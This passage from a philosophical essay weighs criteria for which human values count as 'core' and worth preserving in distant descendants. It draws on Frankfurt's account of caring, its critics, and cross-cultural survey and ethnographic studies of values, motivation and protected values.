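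People can also answer the painless-loss question wrongly. Frankfurt thinks the will is as real as anything outside us and that we often misjudge it. *Backsliding and Bad Faith* (White 2023) discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologizing when she has done nothing wrong. When tempers rise, she still sees the situation as calling for an apology and gives one. If asked, she would say she'd be glad to lose the habit. That is probably true, but someone else in her position might say it only because she likes to think of herself as a person who would be glad. Sakovich argues that caring in Frankfurt's sense requires honesty with oneself, and so does answering the painless-loss question.

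### Why the higher-order desire should count for more

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority. The unwilling addict has a craving and a wish to be rid of it. If the wish is just another desire, we have no reason to say that it represents him any more than the craving does. A third-order desire in favour of the wish would raise the same question, and so would every higher-order desire after it.

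Watson's own solution was to separate what people value from what they merely want. On his view, the addict wants to lose his craving because he judges that a sober life is better. He is thinking mainly about how to live, and considers his desires only because they get in the way. If Watson is right, people's answers to the painless-loss question are a symptom of what they value. The mother objects to losing her love because she thinks it is worth having, and we should ask about her reasons. But such answers can still be good evidence, especially when people find it easier to say what they would hate to lose than to explain why.

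Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the regress by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, after which he faces no further question about what he wants to want. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, answers that people can't settle whether a question remains by deciding that it doesn't. Someone who stops examining her desires because she has run out of stamina has not given the last one any authority. This seems right, and Frankfurt's later view doesn't rely on a decision. It holds that a person is wholehearted when she is satisfied with her desires, meaning that nothing in her moves her to change them. Satisfaction ends the regress because it is not another desire that needs a higher-order desire to approve it.

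Satisfaction does end the regress of higher-order desires, but a person can be satisfied either because she has thought hard about her life or because she has never questioned it. A woman raised to believe that her husband should make every decision may feel no conflict. Her wholeheartedness shows that the deference is really hers, but we wanted to know whether anything would be lost if her great-granddaughters didn't share it.

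Michael Bratman thinks that some attitudes, unlike passing desires, have the authority to represent where a person stands because they organize the person's life over time and so help to make them a single agent. For example, a man with a bad temper might adopt a policy of never treating his wish for revenge as a reason when he decides how to deal with colleagues. The policy connects decisions he makes years apart, much as a plan to become a doctor connects a student's choice of courses with her later choice of hospital. Bratman adds that the policy has this authority only if the man doesn't also have a rival policy that conflicts with it.

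This is a better answer to Watson than a bare appeal to higher-order desires, because the policy organizes the man's life in a way the craving doesn't. It also helps tell core values from peripheral ones, since a value that organizes a whole life is more likely to be core than one a person happened to endorse at one moment. But it explains only why the policy has authority for the man who has it, and implies nothing about people who will never be part of his life.

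### Caring without looking inward

Agnieszka Jaworska doubts that caring requires any second-order attitude. In "Caring and Internality" (2007), she argues that young children can care about things before they can reflect on their desires, and in earlier work she argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can value things. She thinks caring consists largely of a pattern of emotions about the same object. A three-year-old who is devoted to her baby brother is happy when he laughs, frightened when he falls and upset when he goes away. She has no views about whether she should go on feeling this way, but her love is still very different from a trivial desire, such as the wish to flick a crumb.

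Scanlon gives a similar example of a husband who firmly believes that his wife's feelings matter but doesn't think of them when he makes plans, so he has trained himself to stop and consider them. She might appreciate the effort but still wish he didn't need to make it. Unprompted concern is a large part of what people want from one another in friendship and love, and Scanlon thinks it would be odd to say that such concern doesn't fully belong to the person who feels it.

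The painless-loss question could be read as asking what people would object to if they understood the question. The three-year-old would surely object, so this reading handles cases where someone has no second-order attitude, but it doesn't help when the second-order attitude is mistaken. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and blames himself for being weak. If someone had offered Huck a painless way to lose his sympathy for Jim, he might well have accepted, so his sympathy fails the test even though it is the best thing about him.

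A defender of higher-order caring has to say that Huck would want to keep his sympathy if he realized that what he had learned about slavery was wrong. He probably would. But this reply relies on idealized second-order attitudes. The defender then has to choose an idealization, which is difficult, and can no longer simply ask people what they would hate to lose.

### Keeping a value and bequeathing it

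A person may want to keep a value without needing later generations to share it. Frankfurt mentions baseball fans who care who wins the American League batting title. A fan may dread losing interest in baseball, which has shaped every summer of his life, without thinking the future would be any worse if nobody in it had heard of the game. Conversely, an old man who would be relieved to lose his ambition may still hope that his grandchildren have plenty of it.

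To judge descendants, we therefore need a second question. Would you object if they lacked this value but were content without it? The answer to the painless-loss question is at most indirect evidence here, and it can be quite misleading for the things people love most. The mother wants to go on loving this particular boy, and Frankfurt insists that no equivalent could take his place. But the boy will not be there in three thousand years. She can want parents in the distant future to love their children, whoever they are, but that is a more abstract wish. She could have it weakly or not at all and still be unable to leave her son.

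The idea of self-betrayal doesn't carry over to civilizations either. A woman who stopped loving her son would be giving up part of what she is. But a civilization can lose parental love without any parent giving it up, if each generation feels a little less of it than the one before. If that loss is bad, it must be for a reason other than the one Frankfurt gives.

Many people also want their descendants to choose for themselves. Amish communities raise children in the faith but baptize only those old enough to ask for it. An Amish mother may pray every night that her daughter will join. If someone offered to alter the girl's brain to guarantee this, the mother could refuse without caring any less about the faith, because she wants her daughter to choose it freely. A yes-or-no question about whether she wants to pass on her religion would not capture that condition.

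Respect for choice doesn't have to extend to every value. The same mother might think her descendants are entitled to leave the church but not to become indifferent to cruelty. Most people would probably draw such a line, though not all in the same place. This criterion should count a value as core if people would mind its loss even if their descendants had freely chosen it.

People's answers will differ, and a civilization has no single mind that could settle the matter. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises. If "we" means all human beings, a single group with different dispositions could mean that almost nothing counts as a value. If it means only people who are disposed to value the same things, there may be as many sets of values as there are groups. It is also unclear whether "we" includes our descendants. If it does, their contentment without attachments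 carries some weight. The definition of a core value used here refers only to present people, so it leaves out our descendants' views, and a reader could reasonably find that unfair.

A society's constitution may be the nearest thing it has to a higher-order attitude. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. The ban was meant to stop later Germans from giving up that value, even lawfully and even if they wanted to. This looks more like one of Bratman's policies than like a desire. It also shows that people sometimes want to bind their descendants and can be right to try, although slaveholders could have used such a ban to protect slavery.

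### Changing for reasons one accepts

Higher-order caring often gives people a reason to change their reactions rather than keep them as they are. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a passage posted as *Stanovich on CEV*, describes people who have spent their lives supporting inclusion and still recoil at the sight of a disfigured person. Because they are committed to inclusion, they would love to stop recoiling, and they would consider it a success if their grandchildren never felt that recoil.

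Second-order attitudes can also allow specific values to change. The man who loved brass bands at twenty might have been sad to learn that he would be tired of them at fifty. But if he mostly wanted to go on loving music of some kind, a later passion for string quartets gives him what he wanted. Similarly, someone who cares about justice might object to losing her present views on taxation through a blow to the head but welcome being persuaded out of them by a good book.

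That suggests asking how people would lose the value. People want to keep some values only until someone gives them a good reason to drop them, and most political opinions should be like this. With other values, they would distrust the reason. If a philosopher gave the father a clever proof that he ought to stop loving his children, the father would assume the proof contained a mistake. Frankfurt thinks such firmness is part of being rational. A man who calmly weighs whether to destroy the world to save his finger from a scratch has something wrong with him, even if he decides against it.

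A fanatic holds his values just as firmly. An inquisitor who burns heretics wants to burn them, approves of wanting to, and prays for strength when his zeal fades. For forty years his policy has been to act on his hatred of heresy, and that hatred has shaped all his emotions. Frankfurt, Lewis, Bratman and Jaworska disagree about what it takes to value something, but he meets all their conditions, except perhaps Lewis's further condition that the circumstances be ideal. He would be appalled to lose his zeal, even painlessly, and he wants his successors to have it too.

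Frankfurt accepts much of this. He thinks that nobody can rationally pursue death, disability or misery purely for its own sake, but the inquisitor pursues them to save souls. Frankfurt says that when people love things that require them to destroy what others love, there may be no mistake on either side, and they may have to separate or fight. Critics such as Susan Wolf would add that some things are more worth caring about than others. That would exclude the inquisitor's zeal, but it relies on an outside judgment of worth, and anyone who could already make such judgments reliably would have little need to ask people what they want to go on wanting. Jech argues that even wholeheartedness is desirable only if something can show us which objects deserve it. The inquisitor's case supports this, since he would be a better man if he had some doubts.

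A slaveholder of 1700 would also object to losing his taste for mastery, and he would want his sons to inherit it. But the people he enslaved would be glad if he lost it, and if "we" includes them, mastery is no longer something we want to go on having. Counting everyone's answer, especially the answers of those subjected to a value, keeps mastery from qualifying as a core value without assuming that slavery is wrong. It does assume that the enslaved have an equal say, which the slaveholder would have rejected. It also doesn't help when a whole society shares a fanaticism and the people harmed by it live elsewhere or have not been born.

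## Which values nearly all societies share

The third criterion, cross-cultural universality, treats a value as core if nearly all known societies hold it and as peripheral if only a few do. Comparing societies helps because a fanaticism that passes for good sense throughout one country may look mad to people in the next.

A value found in societies with separate histories is unlikely to be a local accident. Suppose each society has a 30 percent chance of adopting a value by luck, perhaps because a popular founder preached it. The chance that ten unconnected societies would all adopt it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten have it, we should look for a common cause, such as human nature or the demands of living in groups. But if nine of them copied it from the tenth, the chance is back to 30 percent, and the ten societies are no better evidence than one.

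People who call a value universal may mean that every society approves of it, that every society ranks it similarly, or that people everywhere understand it the same way. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. In the *Analects*, Confucius holds that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought a son should follow righteousness over his father's wishes when the two conflict. Both men valued family loyalty and justice, but they ranked them differently. Two sisters may both want a fair division of their mother's estate but understand fairness differently, one as equal shares and the other as a larger share for whoever nursed her.

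### What ethnographers have recorded

The best evidence on approval comes from anthropologists' descriptions of other societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others possess. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they derived the seven behaviours from game theory. They predicted that no society would regard any of them as bad.

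The 60 societies come from six regions of the world, and each has at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, including work by someone who lived there for over a year. The team found 962 relevant moral judgments in 3,460 paragraphs, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

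This result is less decisive than it sounds. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it is hard to describe loyalty or bravery in English without seeming to praise it. Two of the three coders co-wrote the paper. The third did not know the hypothesis, but saw only paragraphs that the other two had picked out as relevant. Still, the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval, and they were looking for counter-examples.

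In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "kept her promise" for reciprocity and "split the difference" for fairness, and counted how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method detected approval.

| Value | 60 societies, human coders (Curry and colleagues) | Same 60, computer (Alfano and colleagues) | All 256, computer (Alfano and colleagues) |
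|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 78 |
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Returning favours | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Deferring to superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Fair division | 15 | 58 | 47 |

The low figure for fairness does not mean that most societies reject it. The human coders left out general praise of sharing because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, group members, friends or anyone at all. They also tended to find more of the seven values in societies that ethnographers had written more about, so a value may be missing from the record only because nobody wrote it down.

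The computer's figures are mostly too high. Alfano and colleagues checked it against paragraphs that people had already coded. The human coders had found 138 that praised helping family, while the computer picked out 579, of which 110 were correct. It also counted generosity as a form of bravery, which the human coders did not. Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the 196 new societies are much like the original 60. This is plausible because moral words are about equally frequent in both groups, but that evidence is indirect.

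The researchers also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent exceptions. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. The !Kung of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. The researchers suggest that such cases reflect competition among the seven values. This explanation fits the cattle raid, where daring outweighs respect for property, better than it fits the !Kung, who seem to have placed little value on martial courage.

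Neither study could measure how societies rank these values. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. Revenge was an overwhelming duty in some places, while in others keeping the peace mattered more.

### Whether societies rank values alike

To compare priorities, researchers have to ask people directly. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used a questionnaire listing more than 50 values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice. People rated each as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 for "opposed to my principles" to 7 for "of supreme importance". The researchers then combined the ratings for 45 of these values into scores for ten broader values.

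"Value Hierarchies Across Cultures" (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares values across representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. In all three sets, people on average put benevolence first, meaning concern for the welfare of those close to them. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came next. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle. Stimulation and tradition were near the bottom, and power was last in all three sets.

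Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each sample's ten scores with the average scores of the other samples in its set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was at least .80 for 83 percent of samples. Among the 13 national samples, it ranged from .80 in Chile to .97 among white South Africans.

This agreement is striking, but groups whose values correlate highly can still differ in ways that matter. The values of students in the two North American countries correlated .93 on average with the common pattern. Yet American students ranked hedonism third and universalism seventh, and scored universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm. Much of the agreement came from the bottom of the list, where American students put stimulation, tradition and power, as students elsewhere usually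 did. Universalism's rank is more informative than the correlation to someone who thinks a good future depends on concern for strangers.

The main exceptions were the black African samples, whose correlations averaged .80 for teachers and .73 for students. Respondents in these samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi conjecture that this ordering suits households where ten or more people of several generations have to get along with little privacy. Answers from a few of these samples were also less reliable, perhaps because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is an odd task. But Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so a different ordering there would be a large exception to a universal ranking.

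People may also give high ratings to values they think they ought to hold. Schwartz and Bardi reply that questionnaire answers predict behaviour such as voting, religious observance and choice of occupation, and that in Finland and Israel the wish to look good did not explain the ratings. So people probably do hold the values they report, but this evidence doesn't show that they pursue benevolence harder than power when the two conflict, which is a matter of motivational depth.

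### Whether people mean the same thing

Agreement on a ranking would be worth little if people had different things in mind when they answered. Psychologists test for this by modelling each answer roughly as

answer = τ + λv + error,

where v is how strongly a person holds the value, λ is how much the answer rises as v rises, and τ is the answer people give when v is zero. If λ is the same in every group, the questionnaire has metric invariance, which psychologists take as a sign that the value has the same meaning in each. If τ is also the same, it has scalar invariance, and average scores can be compared fairly. Where people consider boasting rude, for example, they may all give low answers about success, however much they want it. Their τ is lower, and a simple comparison of averages would make them look less ambitious than they are.

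In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022), Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a newer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Each item describes a person's goals in a sentence and asks respondents how much that person is like them. The questionnaire measures 19 values, made by dividing the old ten more finely and adding a few. Almost all of them passed the test for metric invariance. The researchers didn't expect scalar invariance, which is rare with so many groups. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that a shorter questionnaire used across Europe had lacked it too. So the answers are better evidence of how people order their values than of which country values something most.

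More recent work supports this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the newer questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all 19 values consistently. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, found 34 articles using questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory. Questionnaires that describe a person performed better than those that list abstract values.

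However, the 49 groups are not a fair sample of humanity. Researchers recruited participants for their own projects, and in many groups the average age was in the low twenties. Sub-Saharan Africa is represented only by Ghana and South Africa, both surveyed in English. The study therefore provides little evidence about the region where the earlier ranking fitted worst.

Metric invariance is also a fairly limited kind of shared meaning. It shows that answers to related questions go together in the same way across groups. Two men may both want to be someone their family can rely on, even though one takes this to mean handing his wages to his father and the other takes it to mean phoning on Sundays.

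A questionnaire can also leave out values its designers never thought of. Schwartz and Bardi partly address this worry by reporting that researchers in 18 countries could add values they thought were missing, and that all the additions fitted into the existing ten. But these researchers were academics adding to a ready-made list. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts instead from old lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment, and questions whether the standard theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies.

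### Four decades of growing disagreement

Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers for the World Values Survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries the same 40 questions about values. Each country took part at least twice, and national averages moved apart on 27 of the questions. If values were largely universal, we might expect trade, travel and television to have narrowed the remaining differences instead.

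Countries moved apart most on tolerance and self-expression. The spread between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 percent on euthanasia and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Much of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike, and the global divergence seems to have slowed since the 2000s.

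Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020. In Hong Kong it rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between the two widened by half.

These results are compatible with the common ranking. Schwartz and Bardi compared how people ranked ten broad values, and a ranking can stay the same while the gaps between the values' scores change. In their data, teachers and students had very similar rankings but differed significantly on eight of the ten scores. Their study also covers a single period, before 2001, so it can't show whether agreement has since grown or shrunk.

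The two kinds of survey also measure different things. A mother in Lahore and a mother in Melbourne may both put their families' welfare first, but one concludes that a miserable couple should stay together for the children, and the other that they should divorce for the same reason. Their answers would correctly show agreement on a value questionnaire and disagreement on a question about whether divorce is justifiable.

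The divergence is awkward for a criterion that requires core values to be nearly universal. By that criterion, tolerance of homosexuality became a weaker candidate after 1981, partly because Canadians changed their views faster than other people did. It would be strange if the importance of tolerance to a good future depended on how quickly opinion changed in Hong Kong.

National averages can also mislead, because a country can have a typical average even if few of its people hold typical views. In the same surveys, countries whose citizens disagreed more tended to be closer to the world average. South Africa and India, for instance, look fairly typical partly because their citizens differ so much.

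### How abstractly to state a value

How widespread a value is depends heavily on how abstractly we state it. The Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea considered it wrong to take another man's dog out hunting. Few other societies have had a rule about hunting dogs, but many more would agree that people shouldn't use someone's belongings without asking. Curry and colleagues found approval of a still more abstract value, respecting what others possess, in 54 of their 60 societies. They say approval would have been less common if they had asked who may own what, since some societies let only men or chiefs own certain things, and some let people own other people.

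More abstract values are more widely shared partly as a matter of logic. If every society that holds a value also holds a more abstract version of it, then at least as many societies hold the abstract version. We could keep making a value more abstract, moving to "people should settle conflicts without fighting" and finally to "some ways of behaving are better than others", which every society accepts and which rules out almost nothing.

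So anyone can make a value look universal or parochial by changing how much detail they include in its description. Danaher's example of justice and progressive taxation raised the same difficulty about whether a value has survived. Suppose people in the orbital habitats own nothing and borrow their tools from a common store. They have no use for the Orokaiva rule and never need to ask an owner's permission, but none of them would snatch a drill from someone using it. Whether they have lost respect for property depends on which description of that value we choose.

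A sensible rule is to describe a value as specifically as possible while nearly all societies still accept it. We should also be able to describe a society that would violate it, since otherwise no descendants could fail the test. "Respect what others possess" meets both conditions, because nearly all societies accept it and we can imagine one where people take whatever they are strong enough to take. Applying the rule still requires judgment, since there is no natural list of descriptions to choose from. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare values to a colour circle, which researchers can divide into 4, 10 or 19 parts depending on how much precision they need.

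An abstract description can also put good and bad practices under one name. Curry and colleagues count both gratitude and revenge as reciprocity. If reciprocity is core because most societies approve of it, the habitats would apparently have to preserve revenge as well as gratitude. When a description covers practices that we would judge differently, we should count them separately, even though each will then look less universal.

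### Societies that copied one another

The case for universality relied on societies having separate histories, but few do. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 19th century. Christianity and Islam, for example, have spread the same moral teachings across several continents. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that some of it remains. Half of their sources date from 1967 or later, by which time missionaries, traders and colonial officials had reached most of the world.

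Schwartz and Bardi looked for signs that nations had borrowed values from each other by checking whether nations resembled their neighbours more than they resembled the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the difference in correlation averaged only .01. This is good evidence against copying between neighbours, but weaker evidence against copying through empires and schools, which can link distant countries as easily as neighbouring ones. Two of the study's three sets of samples consisted of teachers and students, who have spent much of their lives in institutions that are similar everywhere.

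According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, databases built from ethnographic records also suffer from systematic gaps, unrepresentative choices of society and outdated categories. In many places, the people who explained local morality to anthropologists were probably senior men, who were likely to mention respect for elders.

A defender can reply that borrowing is selective, since societies drop most of the ideas they pick up from their neighbours. If people still hold a borrowed value five centuries later, after changes of ruler and religion, it evidently suits them in some way. That seems right, and it means that ten societies that borrowed a value are better evidence than one, though not as good as ten that arrived at it separately. The evidence will probably get worse. In the World Values Survey, the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength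 over the seven rounds of interviews.

### Common vices and rare virtues

Some values we might hope to lose also rate highly on universality. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. In another set, 90 of 168 societies accepted vengeance by kin groups as legitimate, and 38 of those considered it a duty. Favouring one's own group is more common still. In the study of 60 societies, 73 percent approved of helping one's group, and the coders counted siding with the group in a dispute and going to war for it as forms of help.

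A strict threshold would exclude revenge, but it would also exclude values we want to keep. By the human coders' figures, requiring approval in 70 percent of societies would admit group loyalty but exclude fair division. Lowering the threshold enough to admit fairness would also admit deference to superiors. Including group loyalty isn't absurd, since some loyalty to one's own people is part of friendship and family life. But the figures alone don't distinguish between someone who cares for a sick friend out of loyalty and someone who burns down a neighboring village for the same reason.

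Few societies seem to have thought that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person, although Jains have long tried to avoid harming any living thing. None of the seven cooperative behaviours covers this impartial concern for animals, and neither does the concern for nature in Schwartz's questionnaires, since someone can want to preserve a forest without caring whether a trapped fox suffers. Protecting a particular species is not impartial concern either. The Indian ban on killing cows, which Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention in a comment on Curry and colleagues, does not protect chickens.

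Slavery in 1700 is the clearest example of the problem with identifying core values by counting societies. Slavery then existed across much of the world, and most societies ranked some people far below others. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had signed a protest against slavery, but their fellow Quakers declined to act on it. Anyone counting societies at the time would have considered acceptance of slavery a serious candidate for a core value and opposition to it an oddity of a small sect.

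Counting the answers of the people subjected to a value helps exclude slavery, as it did under higher-order caring. It is less useful for revenge, since people who fear an enemy's revenge may still intend to take their own. It can't help animals, because they can't answer. A better solution is to require that a widespread value also survive reflection, but then the bad values are excluded by reflection rather than by how widely they are shared.

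### When a value has an accidental origin

Many people feel that a value loses some of its authority once they learn they hold it by chance. A woman who believes in free speech may realize that she would have supported censorship had she grown up under a different government. According to the argument from contingent origin, if her descendants drop free speech, they will only have replaced one value held by chance with another.

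The argument somewhat weakens claims to knowledge. If her confidence in free speech came entirely from her schooling, and a different school would have made her equally confident of the opposite, her confidence by itself is poor evidence that free speech is good. She needs reasons that would make sense to someone from the other school, and she may well have some, such as what happened in countries where nobody could report a famine. Modern germ theory also came from a small number of scientists in a few countries, and nobody considers that a reason to doubt it.

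The argument is much weaker against attachments. A mother can learn that hormones and habit explain her love for her children and still have good reason to love them. Similarly, people can know that others love different kinds of songs or landscapes from the ones they grew up with, and still have good reason to want their own to survive.

Universal values don't have more respectable origins either. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because groups need their members to cooperate, self-direction ranks high because groups need people who will work and solve problems without constant supervision, and power ranks last because pursuing it often harms others. If this is correct, people teach their children these values because groups function better with them. That would explain why societies agree on the values, but it wouldn't show that the values are true or worth having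 for their own sake. Anyone who dismisses free speech because of its origins would have as much reason to dismiss kindness.

The same explanation limits what past agreement can show about distant descendants. Every society in these studies consisted of people with human bodies and long childhoods who depended on one another for food and protection. In the habitats, machines might do everything that once required cooperation. If benevolence was only ever a means of keeping groups together, the people there could lose it without harm. But if people today value it for its own sake, they have reason to want it to survive even where no group needs it. Counting the past societies that needed benevolence doesn't settle which is true.

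Universality is therefore more useful for keeping values than for discarding them. If people with different religions, economies and forms of government have nearly all approved of looking after their relatives, we should suspect that a civilization that has stopped doing so has lost something, and ask what replaced it. If only a few societies have ever cared about a value, it is much harder to tell whether they had a local fixation or noticed something the others missed, as the four men in Germantown did.

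## Which values motivate people most deeply

The fourth criterion, motivational depth, treats a value as core if it strongly motivates people and they would be slow to give it up. Widespread approval of a value does not show how much anyone would do for it. Most societies approve of returning favours, for example, but few people organize their lives around it.

People use "depth" to mean at least four properties of a value. Strength is how much the value motivates someone at a given moment, compared with competing values. Persistence is how much of a person's life it lasts. Refusal to trade is how far people will turn down other goods rather than give the value up. A value has an early or evolved origin if it appears in infancy or if natural selection helped to produce it.

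Parents' love for their children usually scores highly on all four, but each can occur without the others. A student may desperately want to pass her June exams but forget them by August, and she would have skipped them if offered the job she wanted. A man may prefer window seats for fifty years and still give one up for a few dollars. A woman who joined a supermarket boycott last month may rarely think about it and expect it to end by Christmas, but no discount would persuade her to shop there before then. Newborn babies like sweet tastes, presumably because sugar was a safe source of energy for our ancestors, yet many adults lose interest in sweets and would give them up for a modest sum.

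Psychologists have studied strength and refusal to trade much more than persistence. In one of the longest studies, Harris and colleagues (2016) compared teachers' ratings of Scottish 14-year-olds with ratings of the same people at 77, and found little correlation between the two. But the ratings covered traits such as perseverance and self-confidence rather than values, and different people did the rating at each age. The study therefore gives some reason not to assume that what motivates people at 20 will still motivate them at 80, but it is only weak evidence that their values change.

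### Desires that give people a reason to live

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished conditional desires, which people have on the assumption that they will be alive, from categorical desires, which give them a reason to be alive. None of the four measures quite captures this kind of depth. Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, lists a fine meal, a nice holiday and a roof over one's head as objects of conditional desires. Typical categorical desires are to be a loving partner, to fight for justice or to finish one's book.

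A woman lost in the desert may want water more intensely than she has ever wanted anything, but she has reason to keep searching for it because she wants to see her daughter again. Her wish to see her daughter is deeper, in Williams's sense, than her thirst, even though the thirst is stronger.

Williams used the distinction to argue that an immortal life would be meaningless. His example is Elina Makropulos, an opera character who has lived for 300 years at the biological age of 42 and is bored with everything. He thought a future life is worth wanting only if it is still recognizably one's own and offers some hope of satisfying one's present categorical desires. He argued that, given enough time, either those desires would change so much that someone else would be living the life, or they would stop motivating the person. Philosophers have disputed both claims. People's characters change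 a great deal within ordinary lifetimes, for instance, but we don't usually conclude that an old woman is a different person from the girl she was.

We could extend Williams's requirement to civilizations and ask whether a future offers any hope for what people now live for. One advantage of this test is that a future could fail it even if everyone in it were comfortable. But people can live for things they don't need their descendants to share, such as finishing a novel. The same goal can also be categorical for one person and conditional for another, as Mitchell-Yellin notes, following the philosopher Connie Rosati. A retired teacher, for example, might write a book simply because he will be around anyway and wants something to do.

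Mitchell-Yellin proposes replacing desires with values in Williams's account. Valuing something means tending to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it fares, to see reasons for responding that way, and to want to protect or promote it. Getting a watch satisfies your desire for it, but you can go on valuing the watch for as long as you have it. On this view, the main threat to a very long life is the disappearance of everything one values, rather than boredom. This version suits distant descendants better, because people are troubled by how little remains in the orbital habitats that they would want to protect.

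A person can live for revenge. Any reason to get up in the morning matters to the person who has it, but a future without vendettas would not be worse, even if it would disappoint some people alive today.

### What people put first, and what they need

We can get evidence of how strongly different motives drive people by asking which matter most to them. In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020) examined data from 27 societies, drawing on the theory that humans evolved separate motives for dealing with recurring social problems. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, which describes a later, larger dataset, lists seven of these motives: protecting oneself, avoiding disease, making friends and allies, gaining status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin.

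People generally rated family motives, such as caring for relatives and keeping a partner, as the most important, and finding a mate as relatively unimportant. This fits the high rank of benevolence in cross-cultural questionnaires. Evolutionary psychologists, however, had devoted far more research to attraction and the choice of partners. Natural selection presumably shaped the search for a mate at least as directly as care for relatives, so people don't necessarily give evolved motives a high priority.

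Family motives are also associated with greater well-being. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caring for Loved Ones the Top Priority for People Worldwide*, two of the researchers had previously found that people who put mate-seeking first were less satisfied with their lives and more likely to be anxious or depressed, while those who put family care and long-term relationships first reported the highest well-being. But loneliness may cause both the mate-seeking and the unhappiness. Ratings also reflect what people think matters most, which may differ from how they act. A father who sincerely puts his family first may still spend every weekend at the office.

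According to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, everyone needs autonomy (acting on choices one accepts as one's own), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (having close ties with others). People are supposed to suffer without these even if they don't care about them. Chen and colleagues (2015) tested this with 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, whose average age was 20. Those who felt their needs were satisfied reported greater well-being, and those who felt thwarted reported more distress. The pattern was similar in all four countries and did not depend on how much people wanted these needs met.

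So a need can be deep even when the desire to meet it is weak. Someone who grew up in the habitats might not want close ties and still be worse off without them. However, the study compared different people's reports at one time, and none of those people came from a society that had abolished lasting ties.

### What people refuse to sell

Most people say there are things they would not do at any price. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call the values behind such refusals protected values and propose that they come from rules about action rather than from concern about results. For example, someone with a protected value for forests will typically refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if her purchase would not affect any forest. She may also consider it just as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one.

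If she really gave forests infinite value, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one would be worth all her time and money, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. If she also gave human life infinite value, she would have no way to divide her time between the two. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is even coherent. More plausibly, she has a rule she hasn't tested against hard cases.

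Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested absolute refusals by interviewing 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 situations. In 57 percent of their answers, the students called an action unacceptable however great its benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify each action they had ruled out. They could do so for about half of these actions, but withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals. In later experiments, people made fewer absolute refusals when the harm was small or unlikely. So when people say "never", they often mean that no benefit they can think of would justify the action if the harm were as bad as they imagine.

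The individual answers show why it is risky to rank values by how often people refuse to violate them. Ninety percent of the students absolutely ruled out a company dumping trash in a local river, but only 64 percent ruled out doctors taking dying patients' organs without consent. The students probably didn't care more about rivers than about patients. They could more easily see how taking organs might save lives than how dumping trash could do any great good. A value can look more protected just because people have trouble imagining a good reason to violate it.

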